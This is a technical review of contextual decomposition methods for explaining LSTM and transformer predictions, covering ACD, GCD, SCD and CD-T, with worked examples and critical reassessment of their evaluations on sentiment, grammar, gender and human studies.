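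The algorithm as printed ranks by signed priority, which at this point puts the full phrase at the bottom of the queue, behind "very" and "not", although it contains the largest change in the sentence. Ranking by the size of the change would select it immediately and give the sequence in the paper's figure, from "good" to "very good" to "not very good". Anyone implementing the method has to choose between the two rankings.

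Singh and colleagues call the priority an interaction score, but it differs from the one in the original CD paper. They subtract only the old group's score, not the added word's. A strongly positive word therefore gets a high priority next to any phrase, even if the two contributions simply add.

*Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, a 2021 overview from the same line of work, likens the procedure to agglomerative hierarchical clustering, in which small clusters merge into larger ones, and keeps the CD interaction score as the criterion for joining them. For text, though, the published algorithm grows each phrase one adjacent word at a time, so it does not merge two long phrases in a single step. It also cannot group a subject with a distant verb without including every word between them.

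For images, the candidates add neighbouring pixels, or on ImageNet, neighbouring blocks of pixels to keep the computation manageable. The search stops after a set number of rounds and then merges the remaining patches one by one. Any method that can score a group of features could replace CD in this search.

### Choosing which interactions count

Jumelet and colleagues also studied an LSTM, but they wanted to know why a language model predicts "are" and not "is" several words after a plural subject. Their model had two layers of 650 units each and was trained on Wikipedia text. The first layer's hidden state is the second layer's input, so β and γ pass from the first layer to the second as well as from one time step to the next.

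Their generalized version, GCD, expands the cell update into the same 15 products as before and lets the user choose which of them go to β. In each product, one factor comes from a gate. The other is content, meaning either the old memory or the candidate. They define these sets:

| Set | Products that go to β |
|---|---|
| Original CD | source × source, source × bias |
| IN | the same, plus source content × outside gate, plus bias × bias while the LSTM is reading the phrase |
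| ¬INTERCEPT | source × source, source content × outside gate |
| INTERCEPT* | source × source, source × bias, source content × outside gate, bias × bias at every step |

The important addition is the product of source content with an outside gate, while the product of outside content with a source gate stays in γ. Jumelet and colleagues borrowed this asymmetry from Arras and colleagues, who trace relevance backwards through an LSTM and send none of it into the gates. The idea is that a gate controls when information passes but does not supply the information.

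Assigning a single product to β instead of γ can change a phrase's score. Suppose a unit's memory is 0.4, all of it from the phrase, and the LSTM then reads a word outside the phrase that writes nothing new to the unit. The forget gate is 0.95, of which 0.5 comes from the bias and 0.45 from outside the phrase, so the new memory is 0.38. The two rules differ on the product 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18. The original rule puts it in γ, leaving 0.20 in β, while IN puts it in β, which then holds all 0.38. With an output gate of 0.6, left whole for simplicity, and an output weight of 2, the unit adds 0.44 to the logit. The network's computation is the same in both cases, but the phrase's score is 0.23 under the original rule and 0.44 under IN.

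IN removes the leak described in the previous section because β now keeps as much of the phrase's content as the memory does. This also holds when the gate closes. If the outside word lowers the gate to 0.05, the outside share is −0.45 and β drops to 0.02, which is all that remains in the memory. β would still be 0.20 under the original rule.

But IN is a poor choice for measuring interactions. The original rule's interaction scores depend on keeping products of "not" and "bad" out of both words' separate scores. When "not" opens a gate for content from "bad", IN includes the product in the score for "bad", so subtracting the separate scores from the phrase's score cancels it. Which set is better depends on whether the goal is to follow a word's information through a sentence or to find which words interact.

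INTERCEPT* measures the model's own contribution. Every word of the sentence counts as outside, while β starts with the network's initial state and adds the product of the biases at each step. The words can affect β only through the gates. The result estimates what the model tends to predict by default, and Jumelet and colleagues used it to look for default assumptions about number and gender. Their initial state is the nonzero state left after running the model on a full stop and an end-of-sentence marker. When they score ordinary phrases, they assign this state to γ.

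GCD also averages over every position of the bias instead of always putting it first. Jumelet and colleagues did not notice how much this matters until after peer review. They then recalculated their results, which changed the numbers but not the conclusions.

### Making the score independent of the sentence

Jin and colleagues require that a phrase's score not depend on the words around it. Neither the original CD nor ACD meets this requirement. ACD's activation rule keeps γ out of β′, but its bias rule does not. In the worked example, changing $W\gamma$ from −1 to −9 lowers β′ from 4.5 to 3.5, though the source hasn't changed.

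They also require that a phrase's score not simply be the sum of its words' scores, since a sum could not show any interaction between the words. They define the score as the average change in the model's output when one masks the phrase, taken over many possible contexts. To score "very" in "The film is very interesting", one would replace the neighbouring words with plausible alternatives, mask "very" in each version, and average the changes in output.

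Jin and colleagues turn this into two methods. Sampling and occlusion (SOC) does what the definition describes and treats the model as a black box, masking the phrase with padding tokens. Sampling and contextual decomposition (SCD) applies the same idea at every activation function inside the network. It first runs the model on the sampled sentences and records the input $h$ that reaches each function φ. Then it computes

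$$\beta' = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{h \in S}\big[\varphi(h) - \varphi(h-\beta)\big]$$

where $S$ is the set of recorded inputs. γ′ is whatever remains of the actual activation.

If a phrase contributes 1 to the input of a tanh and three sampled contexts contribute −0.5, 0 and 0.5, removing the phrase lowers the output by 0.924, 0.762 and 0.443 respectively. SCD assigns the phrase the average, 0.710. The original rule assigns it 0.843 if the actual context contributes −0.5 and 0.602 if it contributes 0.5. SCD assigns 0.710 in both cases, as long as it uses the same samples for both sentences.

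SCD treats the products in an LSTM the same way, subtracting the product without the phrase from the product with it. In the earlier example, the input gate is 0.9, with 0.5 from the phrase and 0.4 from the context, and the candidate is −0.6, with −0.2 from the phrase and −0.4 from the context. The original rule gives the phrase 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.10. IN adds the context's part of the gate times the phrase's part of the candidate, 0.4 × (−0.2), for a total of −0.18. If the actual context were the only sample, SCD would give the phrase 0.9 × (−0.6) − 0.4 × (−0.4) = −0.38, which includes every cross-term. With more samples, it averages the cross-terms over contexts.

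The samples come from an LSTM language model that Jin and colleagues train on the same data as the classifier. For each phrase, they draw 20 contexts by resampling 10 adjacent words. Words further away stay in place and the language model conditions on them, so the score is only approximately independent of the sentence.

Feeding the phrase to the model by itself would also remove the context and take less computation, but Jin and colleagues object that a fragment can be very unlike anything in the training data. To demonstrate this, they trained an LSTM on additional examples that were single words with the wrong labels. Its accuracy on sentences was unchanged, but the scores it gave to isolated words correlated negatively with what the words normally mean (−0.38). SOC and SCD still gave sensible scores. The same objection applies in part to ACD, because its β is close to a forward pass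 on the source alone.

Sampling requires extra runs, and because it averages over contexts, it can hide an effect that a phrase has in one sentence but rarely has elsewhere. Jin and colleagues accept this limitation and describe their method as closer to a global explanation, meaning one of the model's average behaviour, than to an explanation of a single case.

### Decomposition in BERT before CD-T

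Jin and colleagues presented this work at ICLR 2020 and ran it on LSTMs and BERT. They fine-tuned 12-layer BERT models for sentiment analysis on two datasets and for relation extraction (identifying how two entities in a sentence are connected). They report CD, ACD and SCD scores on all three tasks, so they had carried a β/γ split through a transformer more than four years before the first CD-T paper.

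They say little about how they did this and print no equations for attention. They avoid decomposing softmax functions, which produce the attention weights in an attention layer. In layer normalisation, they leave the divisor whole when the phrase is short, assuming that a few words hardly affect it. This improved their results. If the attention weights stay whole, the natural next step is to split only the values and average each part with the same weights. Hsu and colleagues wrote out this rule in July 2024.

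Jin and colleagues may also have tested a different method from the ACD that Singh and colleagues used. They state ACD's activation rule as β′ = φ(β) for any activation function, whereas Singh and colleagues give it for the ReLU. The rule also works for tanh, since tanh(0) = 0, but for a sigmoid gate it would give a source that contributes nothing a share of 0.5. If their LSTM implementation did this, their ACD results are weak evidence about Singh and colleagues' method.

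Neither CD-T paper cites Jin and colleagues. The July 2024 version lists the generalisation of CD to transformers as its first contribution, and the ICLR version claims new decomposition principles for transformers of all types. These claims are too broad, because Jin and colleagues had already used CD to score words in BERT. Hsu and colleagues did publish explicit rules for attention, and in the ICLR version these rules split the attention weights, which Jin and colleagues had avoided doing. Their more substantial contribution is to let the source be an attention head and the target be another component inside the network, whereas Jin and colleagues only scored words and phrases against the final prediction.

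The omission also affected the experiments. In July 2024, Hsu and colleagues tested CD-T's word and phrase scores on a BERT sentiment classifier, using a version of the film-review dataset that Jin and colleagues had used. They compared CD-T with three general attribution methods, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, but not with SCD or SOC.

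## Tests of the scores on sentiment, grammar and human judgement

β and γ can add up even when CD credits the wrong words, so researchers have compared the scores with sentiment labels, a simpler model, arithmetic problems with known answers, the effect of deleting words, English grammar and the opinions of graduate students. Some of these comparisons test whether the scores describe the network, while others mainly test whether they look reasonable to a person.

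### Sentiment labels and a simpler model

Murdoch and colleagues trained one LSTM on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of film reviews with sentiment labels for each review and the phrases inside it, and another on Yelp reviews. On SST, the LSTM classified 87.2% of reviews correctly, compared with 83.2% for a logistic regression, which adds up a fixed weight for each word. On Yelp, the LSTM got 95.4%, compared with 94.3% for a logistic regression that also had weights for short word sequences.

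The first test correlated each word's score with its weight in a logistic regression, for CD and four other methods. The last column of the table comes from a separate test on phrases.

| Method | Word correlation, SST | Word correlation, Yelp | Separation of opposing phrases, SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD | 0.758 | 0.520 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 | 0.33 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.510 | 0.358 | 0.58 |
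| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 | 0 |
| Gradient × input | 0.375 | 0.336 | 0.61 |

Murdoch and Szlam published cell decomposition, the precursor to CD, in 2017. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. To get usable results from it, Murdoch and colleagues corresponded with its creators, then used strings of full stops as the neutral input and rescaled the scores within each review. They also left out about 6% of the Yelp reviews because numerical problems ruined the scores.

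CD has the highest word correlation on SST, by a small margin, and comes second to its own precursor on Yelp. But the linear model is a poor standard for judging explanations of an LSTM. A method that ignored the LSTM and returned the logistic regression's weights would get a correlation of 1. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, reject the test because the linear model ignores word order and context, which the LSTM can use. The correlation is more useful as a warning sign, because an LSTM with 87% accuracy has presumably learned that "awful" is negative, and a method that found no such pattern would be suspect.

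For the phrase test, Murdoch and colleagues searched SST for reviews containing a long phrase (between a third and two thirds of the review) with the opposite label to the whole review. One review begins "It's easy to love Robin Tunney" and turns negative after a "but". They compared the scores of the positive and negative phrases using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. CD's statistic was 0.74, which means that at some cut-off, the share of positive phrases scoring above it was 74 percentage points higher than the share of negative phrases. Integrated gradients gave 87% of the positive phrases a negative score.

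Only CD and leave-one-out can score a phrase directly, so Murdoch and colleagues added up the word scores for the other three methods, which put them at a disadvantage. The labels are also a problem because, as Arras and colleagues point out, they ignore the rest of the sentence. A method that accurately explained the LSTM's final state might give little credit to praise that a later "but" had cancelled, and it would do badly on this test. CD can keep crediting a phrase after the LSTM has forgotten it, and this flaw could account for part of its advantage.

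Short phrases from the Yelp reviews, such as "used to be my favorite", supported the same conclusion. CD gave clearly different scores to their positive and negative parts, while the other four methods gave nearly identical scores. However, the logistic regression determined which parts counted as positive, and the results are shown only in plots, without a summary statistic.

The negation test examines the LSTM itself more directly. Murdoch and colleagues searched SST's training set for phrases of fewer than ten words that combine a negation, such as "not" or "lacks", with something positive or negative, and computed each phrase's interaction score. In a model that only adds up word weights, all these interactions would be zero. CD's scores separated positive negations ("isn't a bad film") from negative ones and placed both kinds near the edges of the distribution for short phrases in general.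 Leave-one-out, the only other method that could score interactions, gave many negations of both kinds scores around zero. This is reasonable evidence that CD detects something non-additive in the LSTM and usually gets its sign right, though the labels don't show how large the interaction should be.

Murdoch and colleagues also averaged the vector β for each word and two-word interaction and found the nearest neighbours of each average. The interaction in "not bad" was close to those in "never dull" and "never fails", and the one in "not entertaining" was close to the one in "not funny". They present these results as anecdotal.

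### Arithmetic and deleted words

Arras and colleagues tested CD on addition and subtraction tasks where they knew what the scores should be. Each input is a sequence of number pairs. Exactly two pairs have a nonzero number in the first slot, and the others have theirs in the second slot, which the network should ignore. For the sequence (0, 0.7), (0.9, 0), (0, 0.6), (0.5, 0), an LSTM trained to add should output 1.4, and one trained to subtract should output 0.4. CD should then give the two relevant positions scores of 0.9 and 0.5 for addition, and 0.9 and −0.5 for subtraction. Arras and colleagues trained 50 LSTMs on each task, all with a single hidden unit.

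On addition, CD's scores correlated almost perfectly with the two numbers, as did those of three other methods. On subtraction, CD failed:

| Method | Correlation with first number (should be 1) | Correlation with second number (should be −1) | Share of total score on the two relevant positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD | −0.259 | −0.500 | 49.4% |
| Occlusion | 0.990 | −0.690 | 25.4% |
| Gradient × input | 0.979 | −0.988 | 98.3% |
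| LRP-all | 0.985 | −0.993 | 99.3% |

LRP-all, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, is the backward method that inspired the IN rule, and it sends no relevance into the gates. CD's results varied widely from one LSTM to another, with a standard deviation of 0.39 for the first correlation. The mean squared difference between the network's output and the sum of CD's two scores was 0.05. A sum that was always zero would have given about 0.042, so CD's scores approximated the output slightly worse than zeros would have.

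Arras and colleagues suggest that saturated gates make CD's linearisation inaccurate. The rule for cross-terms could also contribute. A number counts as negative only if another relevant number came before it, so the LSTM has to combine the two. When only one of them is the source, CD puts their products in γ. The IN rule that Jumelet and colleagues published five months later keeps some of those products in β and would be worth testing on the same task.

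It is unclear how much this failure matters for sentiment models with hundreds of units. Arras and colleagues treat passing the task as necessary but not sufficient for a method to be trustworthy. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) repeats the test and adds that LRP-all, which passes it, does worse when the LSTM has more memory cells. The task also leaves out what CD was designed for, because Arras and colleagues scored only single positions. If the source covered both numbers, the products would stay in β.

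CD did much better when Arras and colleagues deleted words from real sentences. Their bidirectional LSTM sorted SST sentences into five sentiment classes with 46.3% accuracy, and they used 1,849 test sentences of at least ten words. For sentences that the model classified correctly, they removed the one, two or three words with the highest scores for the true class and measured the fall in accuracy. For misclassified sentences, they removed the lowest-scoring words, which should be the ones that caused the error, and measured the rise. On their scale, deleting random words counts as 0 and deleting words in the order given by occlusion (using the change in the class probability) counts as 100.

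| Method | Removing the highest-scoring words | Removing the lowest-scoring words |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-all | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion, change in raw score | 96 | 50 |
| CD | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient × input | 66 | 31 |

This test deletes words from the input and measures the network's response, unlike the tests against labels. CD found the words that supported a correct answer nearly as well as occlusion, which computes its scores by more or less the same deletion. It was noticeably worse at finding the words behind an error. LRP-all did slightly better than CD at both tasks and needs only one forward and one backward pass for a whole sentence, whereas CD needs a pass for each word. The test covered only individual words, not CD's phrase or interaction scores.

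### Default number and default gender

Grammar provides a different kind of standard because English has a definite rule for which noun a verb must agree with. Jumelet and colleagues ran generalized CD (GCD) on sentences that begin like "The boys near the car greet". The language model has to choose between "greet" and "greets", and the singular noun "car" may lead it to the wrong form.

They first measured each word's contribution to the logit of each verb form. The subject made the largest contribution to plural verbs but a relatively small one to singular verbs, which also got support from words with no grammatical number. They then discarded everything except β and checked which verb form had the higher score. If the model relies on the subject, discarding the rest should remove distractions and raise accuracy.

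| Subject and intervening noun | Full model | Subject only (IN) | Biases and initial state only (INTERCEPT*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, none | 100% | 73.3% | 97.3% |
| Plural, none | 100% | 100% | 32.7% |
| Singular, singular | 99.2% | 93.0% | 99.8% |
| Singular, plural | 87.2% | 90.3% | 98.8% |
| Plural, singular | 92.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Plural, plural | 99.0% | 100% | 7.0% |

For plural subjects, β from the subject favours the correct verb every time. The last column shows that the model's biases and initial state nearly always favour the singular. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the model defaults to the singular and predicts a plural verb only when there is evidence for one. The plural forms of these verbs were over five times as frequent in the training text, although the researchers had expected the default to be the more common form. A second, larger language model gave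 similar results.

The 73.3% in the first row is low partly because the output layer has a bias that favours plural verbs on average. Without that bias, the figure rises to 91.3%, and to above 99% when there is an intervening noun. The subject therefore does carry singular information, and the last column is better evidence for a default than the 73.3%.

That column also changes little with the order in which CD averages over the bias, but the results for ¬INTERCEPT, the rule that removes all interactions with the biases, change a lot. Under ¬INTERCEPT, the scores favoured the correct verb in only 7.7% of the simple singular sentences when the bias always came first, but in 69.7% when Jumelet and colleagues averaged over every order. They still write that the model without these interactions strongly prefers plural verbs. The first result supports this claim, but the second doesn't, because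 the scores then favour the singular verb in most of these sentences.

Jumelet and colleagues call the link between plural subjects and verbs causal, but they only selected parts of the activations from an ordinary run, and those parts depend on CD's rules. They did not run the network with the rest of the sentence removed. The full model's errors are also mixed evidence for a singular default. It made more mistakes when a plural noun followed a singular subject (12.8%) than in the reverse case (8.0%). But on another set of sentences, where a name comes between the subject and the verb, it was right for 99.3% of singular subjects and only 68.9% of plural ones. That fits a singular default, though the name could also have caused the errors.

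The model's behaviour on gender is easier to interpret. Jumelet and colleagues used sentences such as "The father likes the woman, because", which the model could continue with "he" or "she". They tested 500 sentences for each combination of genders, once with nouns that specify a gender and once with job titles that only suggest one by stereotype. Even when both job titles were stereotypically female, the full model gave "he" a higher probability than "she" in 84.6% of sentences, so its default to "he" is visible without decomposition.

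Jumelet and colleagues also used GCD to find where the default comes from. β from the biases and the initial state favoured "he" in every sentence, and in 85% to 98% of sentences when they left out the output layer's bias. That bias can be read directly from the model. It is 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she", a difference that by itself would make "he" about five times as likely. In this case the default matches the training text, where "he" is almost four times as frequent as "she".

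GCD can also show how much each noun contributes to a prediction. If the model continues with "she" after a sentence about two women, the prediction alone doesn't show which of them was the reason. Jumelet and colleagues compared each noun's contribution to "he" with its contribution to "she". Nouns for men contributed more to "he" and nouns for women more to "she", with a larger difference for women. The full model's predictions support this. Changing the subject from male to female lowered the model's preference for "he" by 57 to 63 percentage points, and changing the object lowered it by 36 to 41.

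### Word interactions and sentence structure

Saphra and Lopez used their interdependence measure to test whether an LSTM combines words according to grammar. They trained a one-layer language model on Wikipedia text, ran it on English sentences with hand-checked grammatical structure, and measured the interdependence of pairs of words. In "Socrates asked the student trick questions", "trick" is one grammatical link from "questions" and four from "the", even though "the" is only two words before it.

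Nearby words generally interact more, so Saphra and Lopez compared only pairs that were the same number of words apart. They also separated word classes that often gain new members, such as nouns, from those that rarely do, such as prepositions, because the two differ in how predictable they are. Interdependence still mostly fell as grammatical distance grew within these groups, and the trend was clearer for pairs with more words between them.

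This pattern would be expected if the LSTM had learned syntax and CD measured interactions well. But it doesn't test those two assumptions separately, and there is no known correct value for a sentence's interdependence to check the score against. Saphra and Lopez therefore ran a second set of experiments in which they controlled the training data. They generated sequences of random symbols containing a rule like "either … or", in which an opening symbol predicts a closing symbol after a gap. In one training set, the span that filled the gap also appeared elsewhere, so the LSTM could become familiar with it.

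LSTMs trained with a familiar span learned the rule faster, even when Saphra and Lopez used CD to isolate the opening symbol's contribution. But they predicted the closing symbol poorly when the span between the symbols was new. Saphra and Lopez link this to high interdependence between the opening symbol and the span, and argue that the LSTM had used the span as a scaffold for learning the longer rule. The poor predictions are observable without CD, but this explanation relies on CD dividing credit correctly between a symbol and its interactions.

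### Images and adversarial noise

Singh and colleagues illustrate ACD with cases where it seems to show why a network gave its answer. In one film review, the LSTM correctly scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and a later phrase about the film not rising above the ordinary as negative, and went wrong only when it combined them. In a photograph of an ice-hockey player, a CNN's score for "puck" came partly from the player's skates. The direct way to check this is to erase the skates and see whether the score falls.

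They also tested how much ACD's hierarchy changes under adversarial noise, meaning small changes to an image designed to make the network give a wrong answer. They ran five kinds of attack on a network that reads handwritten digits from MNIST. For each image, they ranked the pixels by when each joined the hierarchy and correlated the rankings from before and after the attack. The average correlations over 100 images ranged from 0.59 to 0.76 for ACD. When they replaced CD with occlusion in the same clustering procedure, the correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.26.

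Singh and colleagues take this as evidence that ACD captures fundamental features of the image and ignores spurious noise. But the noise did affect the network, since its prediction changed. A ranking of pixels by brightness would be even more stable, and it would contain no information about the network. The lower correlations for occlusion might mean that it is erratic or that it reflects some of the attack's effect, and stability alone cannot show which.

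### What people do with the scores

Singh and colleagues surveyed eleven graduate students at their own university, all of whom had taken a machine-learning class. The first task was to look at explanations from two models and pick the more accurate model. To make the worse model, they shuffled some of the better model's weights, which lowered its accuracy from 85.8% to 79.8% on SST, from 97.7% to 79.6% on MNIST and from 42.8% to 32.3% on ImageNet. (*Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* describes the worse model as having "randomized weights", which sounds like a much more damaged network. On ImageNet, Singh and colleagues shuffled only 0.8% of them.)

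Each question showed two predictions, one that only the better model got right and one that only the worse model got right, so students couldn't identify the better model just by checking which predictions were correct. Each student answered 36 questions, three for each combination of four methods and three datasets.

On SST, students did better than chance with ACD and with ordinary CD, but not with integrated gradients or occlusion. The difference between ACD and CD was not statistically significant, so for text the study supports CD scores but not the hierarchy that ACD adds. All the methods did about equally well on MNIST. ACD was the only method to beat chance on ImageNet, but its advantage over the others was not significant (p-values between 0.07 and 0.15).

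Eleven students answering three questions give 33 answers for each method on each dataset. Even if those answers were independent, a method would need 22 correct (67%) to beat guessing at the usual 5% level. They probably weren't independent, because the questions for every method used the same three sets of examples. If the students all saw the same sets, as the survey's design suggests, an example that suited one method would have shifted all eleven students' answers in the same direction. Adding students without adding examples would not fix this.

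In July 2024, Hsu and colleagues ran a similar survey for CD-T, again with eleven graduate students. They used BERT models for film reviews (SST-2) and for sorting news articles into four topics (AGNews). They compared CD-T with integrated gradients, LIME (which fits a simple model to the network's responses to altered inputs) and SHAP (which estimates Shapley values). Each student answered 24 questions, which again gave 33 answers per method for each dataset.

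The damage to the worse models was much greater this time. Their accuracy fell from 92.4% to 60.9% on SST-2, where guessing would give 50%, and from 95.1% to 66.7% on AGNews. That should have made the choice easier, but students using LIME or SHAP still scored at chance or slightly below it. They did better with CD-T, though integrated gradients was about as good on film reviews and better on news. Hsu and colleagues report no significance tests. Each question also showed only one prediction, without the second example that Singh and colleagues had added to stop students from picking the model with the right answer.

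The students in the CD-T survey saw individual words shaded in blue according to the size of their contribution. The shading did not show phrases, interactions, or whether a word counted for or against the prediction. The survey therefore tested CD-T as a way to highlight important words, which many other methods do with less computation.

The second task in both surveys was to rank four explanations of the same prediction by how much each made the student trust the model, which, unlike picking the better model, has no correct answer. ACD's average rank on ImageNet was 3.5, where 4 was the best, and it ranked significantly higher than every other method on both ImageNet and SST. CD-T's average rank was 2.1, where 1 was the best. ACD's ImageNet rank would be 1.5 on that scale, and random rankings would average 2.5. Hsu and colleagues describe CD-T as ahead of LIME and SHAP and as comparable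 to integrated gradients or slightly better.

An explanation can earn high trust without being accurate. In both surveys the students ranked only explanations of correct predictions by the better model. A method that always highlighted sensible words, whatever the network had computed, would do very well. ACD's presentation could also have affected its rank, because it shows groups of words or pixels that the other methods don't, and students may have liked the extra detail. A fairer test would include predictions that a model got right for a bad reason, where a good explanation should lower trust.

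Hsu and colleagues' results contain a likely example. They list the phrases that CD-T scored highest for each news topic and say that all clearly reflect their topics. The list for world news includes "(afp) afp-french" and "press) canadian press-", and the one for sport includes "sports network)", which are all fragments of news-agency credits. If the classifier relies on them, CD-T has found something true and useful about it, and a reader who understood the finding would trust the classifier less.

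## How the split is carried through a transformer

When the source is a phrase, β starts as the vectors of the words in the phrase and γ as the vectors of the other words. CD-T can start this way too. But a circuit consists of components inside the network, and an attention head's output can't be divided by word because it is already a weighted mixture of everything the head attended to. Hsu and colleagues needed another way to divide it, as well as rules for the operations between the head and the target.

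### A head as the source

They compare the head's output with its average. If $a_x(s)$ is the output of head $s$ on input $x$, and $\mu(s)$ is its average output over a reference set of inputs, then

$$\beta_s = a_x(s) - \mu(s), \qquad \gamma_s = \mu(s)$$

Suppose one entry of a head's output is 3 on a particular IOI sentence and averages 0.5 over sentences of the same form with random names. Then β is 2.5 and γ is 0.5. If another head outputs 2 in that entry on every such sentence, its β is zero, and the decomposition attributes nothing downstream to it, even if the model would fail without it. Mean ablation also misses this head, because replacing its output with its average changes nothing. Hsu and colleagues intend this resemblance. In the ICLR version, they compare the choice of starting split to the choice of ablation method and warn that the right one can depend on the task.

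In practice, the choice is which reference set to average over. For IOI, Hsu and colleagues use the random-name sentences. For greater-than, they use 100 prompts with impossible endings, in which the final year comes before the starting century. Their third task is docstring completion, in which a small model predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation, and there they use prompts with random variable names. Earlier researchers had designed the IOI and docstring reference sets by hand for this kind of experiment, although Hsu and colleagues advertise CD-T as needing no manually crafted examples.

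Ordinary text has no such matched prompts, so Nur'aini and colleagues use the average over 75 Indonesian sentences, with equal numbers from each sentiment class. The balance matters because an uneven set would put part of the sentiment signal into γ. If a head outputs 1 on positive sentences and −1 on negative ones, and 80% of the reference sentences are positive, its average is 0.6. A positive sentence then has a β of 0.4 and a negative one a β of −1.6, even though the head separates the two classes symmetrically. With a balanced set the values are 1 and −1. Even then, β includes every other way the sentence differs from a typical one, such as its topic, whereas averaging over random-name sentences leaves little in β except which names appeared where.

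Once the source has been split, everything else at that point belongs to γ: the embeddings, the other heads, the MLPs and the source's own average. The source's β enters the residual stream, and because later layers only add to the stream, β has a direct route to the output. It also reaches the output through later attention layers and MLPs, each of which needs a rule. A head in the last layer of GPT-2 small is followed by only one MLP, a final layer normalisation and the output matrix. A head in the first layer is followed by eleven more blocks, so its score depends much more on the rules.

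β goes through every module between the source and the target, so the result combines the source's direct and indirect effects on the target. In July 2024, Hsu and colleagues called it the direct effect and compared it with path patching, which isolates direct effects. In the ICLR version, they say that CD-T covers both at once without distinguishing them, which fits the procedure better.

### Attention with the weights left whole

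The July 2024 rule splits only the values. Each value vector is a linear function of the stream, so it divides into $\beta^v_j$ and $\gamma^v_j$ without difficulty, and the head's ordinary attention weights then average each part separately:

$$\beta^a_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\,\beta^v_j, \qquad \gamma^a_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\,\gamma^v_j$$

Since $\beta^v_j + \gamma^v_j = v_j$, the two sums add up to the head's output. Hsu and colleagues say they could have split the weights too, but that splitting only the values was easier to implement and gave reliable results.

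Under this rule, β within one attention layer is the amount the output would change if the source's contribution were removed from the values while every attention weight stayed fixed. The attention weights act like an LSTM's gates, and the rule assigns the source its own content times the whole gate, nearly as the IN rule of Jumelet and colleagues does.

### Splitting the weights as well

The ICLR version splits the queries and keys too, sharing out any bias in proportion to the two parts. A query and a key that each have two parts give a dot product with four terms:

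$$q_i \cdot k_j = \beta_{q_i}\cdot\beta_{k_j} + \beta_{q_i}\cdot\gamma_{k_j} + \gamma_{q_i}\cdot\beta_{k_j} + \gamma_{q_i}\cdot\gamma_{k_j}$$

Hsu and colleagues keep only the first term, in which both factors come from the source, as the relevant score. They put the relevant scores through a softmax of their own to get relevant weights, and the irrelevant weights are whatever remains of the real ones:

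$$\beta^{\alpha}_{i,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{\beta_{q_i}\cdot\beta_{k_j}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \gamma^{\alpha}_{i,j} = \alpha_{i,j} - \beta^{\alpha}_{i,j}$$

In a GPT-style model, both softmaxes leave out later positions, as usual. The head's output is again a product of sums, and again only the term made entirely of source factors goes to β:

$$\beta^a_i = \sum_j \beta^{\alpha}_{i,j}\,\beta^v_j, \qquad \gamma^a_i = y_i - \beta^a_i$$

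A two-token example with single numbers in place of vectors shows how the rules differ. The query is 2, with 1 from the source and 1 from the rest of the network. Token 1's key and value come entirely from the source, and token 2's come entirely from the rest of the network.

| | Key | Value | Score | Weight | Relevant score | Relevant weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 (all β) | 1 (all β) | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.731 |
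| Token 2 | 1 (all γ) | 1 (all γ) | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.269 |

The head attends equally to both tokens and outputs 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. Under the July 2024 rule, β is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and γ is also 0.5. Under the ICLR rule, β is 0.731 × 1 + 0.269 × 0 = 0.731, which leaves 0.269 for γ.

The source and the rest have identical roles in this example, so an even split looks natural, and it is also the Shapley value if the two are the players. The ICLR rule instead gives 0.731 to whichever one the user labels as the source. If each is scored as the source in a separate pass, their β values add up to 1.462 in a head whose output is 1. The β values of different sources therefore need not sum to the activation, although β and γ within a single pass still do so exactly.

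Hsu and colleagues give no reason for changing the rule and do not compare the two versions on the same task. Kersten, Jumelet and colleagues (2021) had already used the new softmax formula in *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method* to extend GCD to a language model that combines LSTMs with a single attention head. They compared this model with a plain LSTM in English and Dutch, checking whether the subject of a sentence contributed more to the correct verb form than to the wrong one. The two models differed on plural subjects, which sometimes contributed more to the singular verb. The comparison can't show whether that difference came from the models or from the attention rule.

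### Weights that always sum to one

The relevant weights come from their own softmax, so they always sum to 1. Even if a source adds nothing to any score, its relevant scores are all zero, and the softmax of $n$ zeros gives each position a weight of $1/n$. Since the real weights also sum to 1, the irrelevant weights must sum to zero. In the two-token case they are −0.231 and 0.231.

This matters most when the source supplies content that a later head uses. Suppose a head at the tenth position of a text puts 0.9 of its weight on the third position, and the source's only contribution is 1 to the value there. Removing the source would lower the head's output by 0.9, and the July 2024 rule assigns the source 0.9. The ICLR rule averages over all ten positions equally and assigns it 0.1. It would still assign 0.1 if the head's weight on the third position were 0.01. In this situation, β under the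 ICLR rule depends on the number of positions but not on the attention weights. With a hundred positions, it would be 0.01 in both cases.

A softmax over zeros gives every position equal weight, much as an LSTM gate with zero input is half open. Under the ICLR rule, as under the original one, the source's content passes through attention with these equal weights.

A source that does contribute to the scores can still have nearly uniform relevant weights, because the relevant score is the product of the source's part of the query and its part of the key. Say a head gives one of ten positions a score of 8 and the others zero, so the real weight on that position is 0.997. If the source supplies a tenth of the query and a tenth of the key, its relevant score is a hundredth of 8, or 0.08, and the relevant weight is 0.107, close to the uniform value of 0.1. A single head out of 144 will often supply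 only a small fraction of a later head's input, so its relevant weights should often be nearly uniform, though nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

### Sources that change where a head looks

Splitting the attention weights lets CD-T credit a source for redirecting a later head's attention only if the source also supplies some of that head's values.

In another example, the query is again 2, with 1 from the source and 1 from the rest, but the keys and values come entirely from the rest. Both are 1 for token 1 and 0 for token 2. The scores are 2 and 0, so the head puts a weight of 0.881 on token 1 and outputs 0.881. Without the source, the query is 1, the scores are 1 and 0, and the output is 0.731. The source therefore raises the output by 0.150 by increasing the weight on token 1. But both rules multiply some set of attention weights by $\beta^v$, which is zero here, so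 both give β = 0 and assign the whole 0.881 to γ.

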